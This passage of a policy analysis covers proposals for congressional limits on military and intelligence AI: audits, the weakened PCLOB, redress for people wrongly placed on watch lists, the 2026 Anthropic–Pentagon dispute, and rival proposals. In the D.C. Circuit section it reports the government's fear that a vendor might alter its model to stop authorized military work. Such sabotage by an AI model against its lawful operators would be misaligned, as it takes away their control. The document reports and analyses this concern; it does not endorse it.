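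Critics of the 1962 act argue that its paperwork slows contracts and discourages new companies from bidding. Toh and Ayoub reply that the act requires only information that businesses track or estimate anyway, and that contractors can recover the cost of complying. This argument is more convincing for Palantir than for a small company that has never sold to the government. Certified prices would help the agency avoid overpaying for the software but not find out how many innocent people the software flags.

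### Oversight from outside the agency

NSM-25 did not require the agency to report on its compliance to Congress or to an outside body such as PCLOB. Toh and Ayoub criticize both omissions, but their recommendations focus mostly on Congress. Besides the annual risk reports in the AWARE Act, they want the leaders of the Armed Services committees to request a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The GAO would examine how the Department of Defense protects privacy, civil rights and civil liberties when it buys, develops and uses AI, including whether it complied with NSM-25.

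An audit is one of the easiest parts of the program to carry out, because committee leaders can request one without passing a law. The auditors would now have fewer rules to measure the department against, but they could still find out what it did while NSM-25 was in force. They could recommend changes but not order them. A single audit would also go out of date quickly if the vendor kept updating the software.

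Congress would need people who could understand the results. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and budget cuts to its support agencies have left lawmakers relying on industry groups and experts with a stake in the rules. Toh and Ayoub propose a science and technology hub with its own specialists. A good specialist would look past a vendor's claim of 99 percent accuracy and ask how many of the people the system flagged were innocent. To check this for a classified system, the specialist would need a security clearance and permission to see the relevant records.

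They also want Congress to set up a commission, with members from civil society, to study the risks of using the same foundation models for commercial and military work. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The commission would consider whether models built only for the military would be safer. Its answer could affect what the agency buys next, but it would not check the software the agency already has.

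PCLOB would be a more natural choice to review watch-list software, since it exists to examine counterterrorism programs, but it has no quorum. The board is designed to have five members, according to The Record, and needs three for a quorum. Trump fired three Democrats in January 2025, leaving Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. A federal judge ruled in May that two of the firings were illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling while the government appealed.

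The appeal was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026, when Toh's colleague Hannah James urged the court to protect the board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James 2026). Williams is also the only board member who appears in the 2026 announcements on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page.

The board still does some work. The Record reported that the board could not open or close projects without a quorum, although its staff could continue those already approved. Williams said in a 2025 speech that a policy the full board adopted in October 2024 lets the staff publish reports as long as one member remains. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), the staff released a favorable report on section 702 surveillance that year, and Sen. Ron Wyden dismissed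 it as a call for more warrantless spying. A later staff report concluded that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor and clarity.

The staff can still criticize an agency, but they may be unable to open a new investigation into the watch-list software. If Williams left, they might not be able to publish one either. The court case matters because a president who can fire members at will can push the board below its quorum at any time, as lawmakers quoted by Senator Ron Wyden's office (2025) warn. A law that required agencies to report to PCLOB would do little good if the president could do that whenever a report was embarrassing.

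### Redress

Suppose the software flags a journalist who often travels to interview militants, and the agency puts her on the watch list. NSM-25 gave her no way to contest the listing, and its successor, NSPM-11, doesn't either. Both disclaim any right that she could enforce in court. Toh and Ayoub criticize NSM-25 for depriving people in her position of "a meaningful opportunity to challenge or seek redress", but neither their recommendations nor Toh's December 2025 essay on the NDAA contains a procedure for providing one.

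Secrecy makes such a procedure difficult to design. The journalist may know only that an embassy refused her a visa. She would have to discover that she was on a watch list, and then that software had helped put her there. To show that the score was wrong, she would need to know what went into it. The agency might refuse to tell her because the information is classified, and the vendor might object that it is a trade secret. Vendors have used intellectual property law and confidentiality agreements to keep agencies from disclosing information about the role of their technology in surveillance.

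A court might dismiss the journalist's case before considering any of this. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to. The journalist would face a similar problem if she could not prove the agency had scored her.

The consequences are worse if the military uses the same score to choose targets. Civilian victims of US military action generally depend on an ad hoc compensation system. The Department of Defense has a framework for investigating civilian harm, but it does not address the role of AI. Investigators might therefore learn that a strike killed the wrong man but not that a bad score led the military to him. Toh and Ayoub warn that the military could then repeat the error. They also want clearer guidance on how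 to divide responsibility among operators, commanders and the companies that build the systems.

The government already has one procedure that partly gets around the secrecy. Executive Order 14086, which Biden signed in 2022, lets people in the European Union and certain other places complain about how US intelligence agencies handled their data. They do not have to prove that an agency collected it. Officials with security clearances investigate, and a special review court can hear an appeal. The complainant receives a standard reply that neither confirms nor denies any surveillance. The order was still in use in July 2026, when Williams met an EU commissioner to discuss PCLOB's role under it.

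Congress could create a similar procedure for people who suspect that AI has wrongly labeled them a threat. It would have to go further than the European procedure, in which reviewers look for violations of surveillance rules. An agency can follow every rule and still be wrong about the journalist, so reviewers would need the power to correct honest mistakes. Agencies would have to record which decisions relied on a score, because otherwise even a reviewer with full access to the files might not be able to tell.

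## How the program compares with those of other groups and of officials

Other civil-liberties groups agree with Toh that Congress should set limits on national security AI, and some want to ban more than he does. Pentagon leaders reply that the military already has to obey the law, and that the greater danger is adopting AI too slowly. This disagreement was at issue in early 2026, when the Department of Defense ordered Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its language model, Claude.

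### The Anthropic dispute

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the military use it to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the department told the company to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

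Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" when they met on February 24, but said he had other vendors to choose from and that none of them would ever hold a veto over the department.

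He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilizing industry, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second implied that it was essential to the military.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and told defense contractors to stop doing business with it. Lee (2026) points out in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* that the government usually reserves that label for foreign adversaries. By May the department had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and other competitors.

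Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it, denied the company due process and violated the supply chain statute. By then the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic had secret access to Claude once the military was using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose reasoning is hard to inspect.

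In September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorized work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work.

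On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case.

Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, so neither is likely to settle whether the military can use AI for the two purposes in dispute. Even the California court said the department was free to choose another vendor. If Anthropic wins both cases, the department can still buy a model from a company that accepts "all lawful uses".

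The restrictions were also a weak safeguard while they lasted. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use, so it could rely only on the department's promise.

Toh spoke on the Tech Policy Press podcast on the afternoon of Hegseth's deadline (transcript in Hendrix (2026), *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*). He criticized the government's treatment of Anthropic, but he did not want companies to set the limits. He said the dispute had exposed the weakness of relying on a private supplier to hold the department to "essentially constitutional and legal restrictions". He wanted Congress to write the rules and, in the meantime, to use its investigations of military action in Venezuela and Iran to ask how the department was using AI.

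Hegseth announced the designation during the recording, and Toh immediately doubted that it was legal. The statute Toh quoted defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and it allows the department to exclude a company only if milder measures are not reasonably available. Toh noted that the department could have canceled the contract instead. The California court later agreed that Anthropic did not fit the definition. But Toh's argument was based only on the wording of that statute, and the D.C. Circuit has so far sided with the government on the other statute.

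Toh's view that Congress should settle the matter has support outside civil-liberties groups. Daniel Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) agrees with the Pentagon that it should have the final say over lawful uses. But he warns that companies and officials will treat guardrails as negotiable if contract pressure can remove them, and he wants Congress to write them into law.

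### Groups that would ban more

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) takes a position close to Toh's on purchased data. In March 2026 it joined a coalition letter, published by Demand Progress (2026), that urged Congress to renew FISA only if agencies had to get court orders before buying sensitive information about people in the United States. The Electronic Privacy Information Center made a similar demand in April in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott 2026). Toh and Ayoub endorse the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would restrict many of the same purchases. The House passed it 219 to 199 in 2024, but it did not become law. The coalition gains more leverage by tying its demand to the renewal of a surveillance power the government wants to keep than it would by backing a separate bill.

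The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also supports the bill but goes further. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a House subcommittee in June that EFF opposes any use of generative AI for mass government surveillance. Toh and Ayoub would limit the data agencies can buy, but their recommendations do not rule out all such use.

Guariglia's reason is that Americans owe much of their privacy to the difficulty of invading it. An agency once needed many people to follow one person, so it could not follow everyone. Now it could use a language model to infer that a man belongs to a particular mosque from his visits to its website, his responses to its social media posts and the presence of his phone nearby during services. Some of that information may be public, so a ban on buying data would not always prevent the inference. A ban on mass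 surveillance might, but Congress would have to define the term, because an agency that searched a year of phone records from around a naval base could say that it was looking for one spy.

Guariglia also wants Congress to write a law on classified information, because the executive branch now largely decides for itself what to keep secret. The public summaries that Toh and Ayoub propose would depend on those decisions, so EFF's idea addresses a weakness in their program. But Guariglia does not explain who would overrule an agency that classified too much.

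Amnesty International USA asked for the broadest ban. In its June letter to the House Armed Services Committee, *Recommendations for FY27 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) Markup* (2026), the group urged lawmakers to prohibit "stand alone generative AI that is based on invasive mass data collection". Amnesty argues that most large commercial models depend on data scraped from the web, often in violation of people's privacy. Read literally, its proposal would cover most of the models the Pentagon now buys.

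This would be a poor substitute for Toh and Ayoub's approach because it sorts systems by the source of their training data rather than by how the military uses them. The department might have to stop using a chatbot to summarize maintenance manuals but could keep a targeting system trained only on its own drone footage. Toh and Ayoub would put most of the safeguards on the targeting system.

Toh and Ayoub stand out more for their attention to the defense business than for their position on surveillance. Guariglia warns about lobbying and vendors' commercial secrecy, and Amnesty criticizes Google and Meta for relaxing their limits on military work, but neither proposes anything on contract prices or campaign finance. Toh and Ayoub's demand for data rights is probably the most useful part of their work on contractors, because a ban or a testing rule is hard to enforce if the government cannot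 inspect what it bought.

### Approval from Congress in advance

In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026), who works at LawAI, offers a different answer to the problem of vague laws. He doubts that Congress can foresee every important design choice in a government AI system. He proposes that Congress ban AI by default in a few sensitive areas, then decide on exceptions one system at a time. The areas he suggests include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country.

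If the FBI wanted a system that combined purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications to find possible crimes, it could build and test one. But the president would have to send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its permitted users and its test results. Congress could demand changes and would then have to pass a law before anyone could use the system. Officials who knowingly broke the rule and vendors who knowingly helped them would face civil and criminal penalties.

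O'Keefe is worried about obedience as well as error. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, and they have reason to, since they can go to prison for following it. A president who replaced them with AI systems built to obey would remove that check on his power. Testing for accuracy would not help, because a system could find crimes very accurately and still look for them only among the president's opponents.

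The plan would stop agencies from granting their own waivers, but it depends heavily on a Congress that has struggled to pass its annual defense bill. O'Keefe acknowledges that gridlock is a reasonable concern, and he proposes a technical office with separate staff for each party to help lawmakers judge proposals. Gridlock would at least leave the ban in place, whereas under present law it leaves agencies free to act.

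His exceptions are a bigger problem for people on watch lists. He suggests approving "narrow" AI systems in advance because they are unlikely to replace many civil servants. Software that only scores people as possible terrorists might qualify, and an agency that used it abroad might not need approval at all.

The four proposals compare as follows on the main questions in Toh's program.

| | Who sets limits | What is banned | Who checks | What the public learns | What a harmed person can do |
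|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toh and Ayoub | Mainly Congress | Weapons that cannot meet a human judgment standard; buying legally protected data | Congress, its auditors and Pentagon testers | Unclassified summaries of high-impact systems | No procedure, though they criticize its absence |
| Guariglia | Congress and the courts | Generative AI for mass surveillance; buying data that would otherwise need a warrant | Judges, Congress and outside researchers | More about security flaws and safeguards, with less classification | Unstated |
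| Amnesty International USA | Congress | Generative AI built on invasive data collection | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| O'Keefe | Congress, one system at a time | AI in designated uses, unless Congress approves it | Congress, with a new technical office | Unstated | Unstated, though officials would face penalties |

### The officials' case for speed

Hegseth told senators in April that the United States has to "stay ahead" in military AI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made the case in more detail to a House subcommittee in May. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) said the Pentagon's old way of buying technology often produced software that was obsolete when it arrived or solved the wrong problem. Meanwhile, analysts spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat.

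Stanley says Project Maven succeeded because its engineers worked alongside its users, studied how they made decisions and built the software around them. If he is right, a long review before anyone uses a system could make it worse, because its developers would learn about its faults later. He credits Maven and a related data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran, and with cutting the time to coordinate targeting there from weeks to hours.

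These figures measure speed and volume. Stanley told lawmakers that the question was no longer "whether it works", but he gave them no error rate or estimate of civilian deaths.

Amnesty reports that on the first day of the war a US strike hit a school in Minab, killing 156 people, including 120 children. The school had once been part of a neighboring military compound, and a preliminary US investigation reportedly blamed outdated data. Journalists and other organizations quickly confirmed that the school had been separate from the compound since at least 2016. Amnesty does not show that AI selected the school, but a military that chooses targets faster has less time for such checks.

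Toh replies that safeguards can make the military more effective. On the podcast, he rejected the assumption that guardrails and rapid adoption are "fundamentally incompatible", and argued that limits like Anthropic's could reduce mistaken targets and accidental firing. An untested system can therefore harm national security as well as civil liberties. Guariglia adds that the government needs to be more open if it wants the public to trust its use of AI.

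Toh also pointed out that Anthropic had developed Claude with the company's limits in mind and that Claude was still one of the best models available. This is weaker evidence, because the limits on military use were contract terms, which do not slow down a model or delay its release. The assessments and tests that Toh wants could do both.

However, the Pentagon already accepts long delays for other reasons. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing the company to support top secret projects. Officials evidently think protecting secrets is worth the wait, and Toh could fairly ask why protecting civilians is not. The comparison is imperfect, since the department clears a company once but might have to test its model again after every major update.

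In a January speech, Hegseth defined responsible AI as accurate systems used "within the laws governing the activities of the department". This argument from existing law does not depend on speed. The best case for it is that voters elect the president and Congress, but not Anthropic. If a company can decide which lawful operations its software will support, it has some control over national defense without answering to the public for the result.

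Toh agrees that a company should not have that job, but he disagrees about how much the law has settled. He thinks large-scale AI analysis of Americans' data conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, but acknowledges that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has directly addressed the question. Until one of them does, the department's own lawyers will largely decide what "all lawful uses" includes, often in secret.

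The other guest on the podcast, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, wondered why the military would be involved in domestic surveillance at all. Toh answered that it collects Americans' messages while monitoring foreigners, and that it buys commercial data that mixes information about Americans and foreigners. The National Security Agency is part of the Department of Defense, and Toh said it was unclear how much data the two share.

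Trump told *Time* in April that he would not let AI make lethal decisions, but a remark in an interview does not bind the military or the next president. Later that month, Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand told Hegseth at a hearing that she had not yet heard him rule out letting AI make the final decision on a target.

Former officials are divided. Gregory Allen, who helped design the department's AI policy and served under both Trump and Biden, told ABC News that the present system protects effectively against misuse. He and Toh describe Directive 3000.09 in much the same way, but Allen has more confidence in its senior review than the record supports, since the department had never used that review as of 2019. He also believes that American military AI performs better than Russia's, but that Russia is willing to introduce AI faster because it cares less about killing civilians and its own troops.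 If so, the United States gives up some speed to avoid those deaths.

Michael Horowitz, who has worked on Pentagon policy for AI weapons, shares some of the concerns on both sides. He told the Big Technology Podcast that crushing Anthropic would be bad for American innovation. He also said no one is more eager for military systems to work than the people who fight with them, because "people die" when the military releases something that doesn't work well.

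That is a good reason to expect the armed forces to test their weapons even if Congress never requires it, but a weaker reason to expect agencies to test their surveillance systems. Soldiers will complain about a drone that crashes or fires on their own side, but an analyst who puts an innocent journalist on a watch list may never learn of the mistake, which harms neither the analyst nor the agency.
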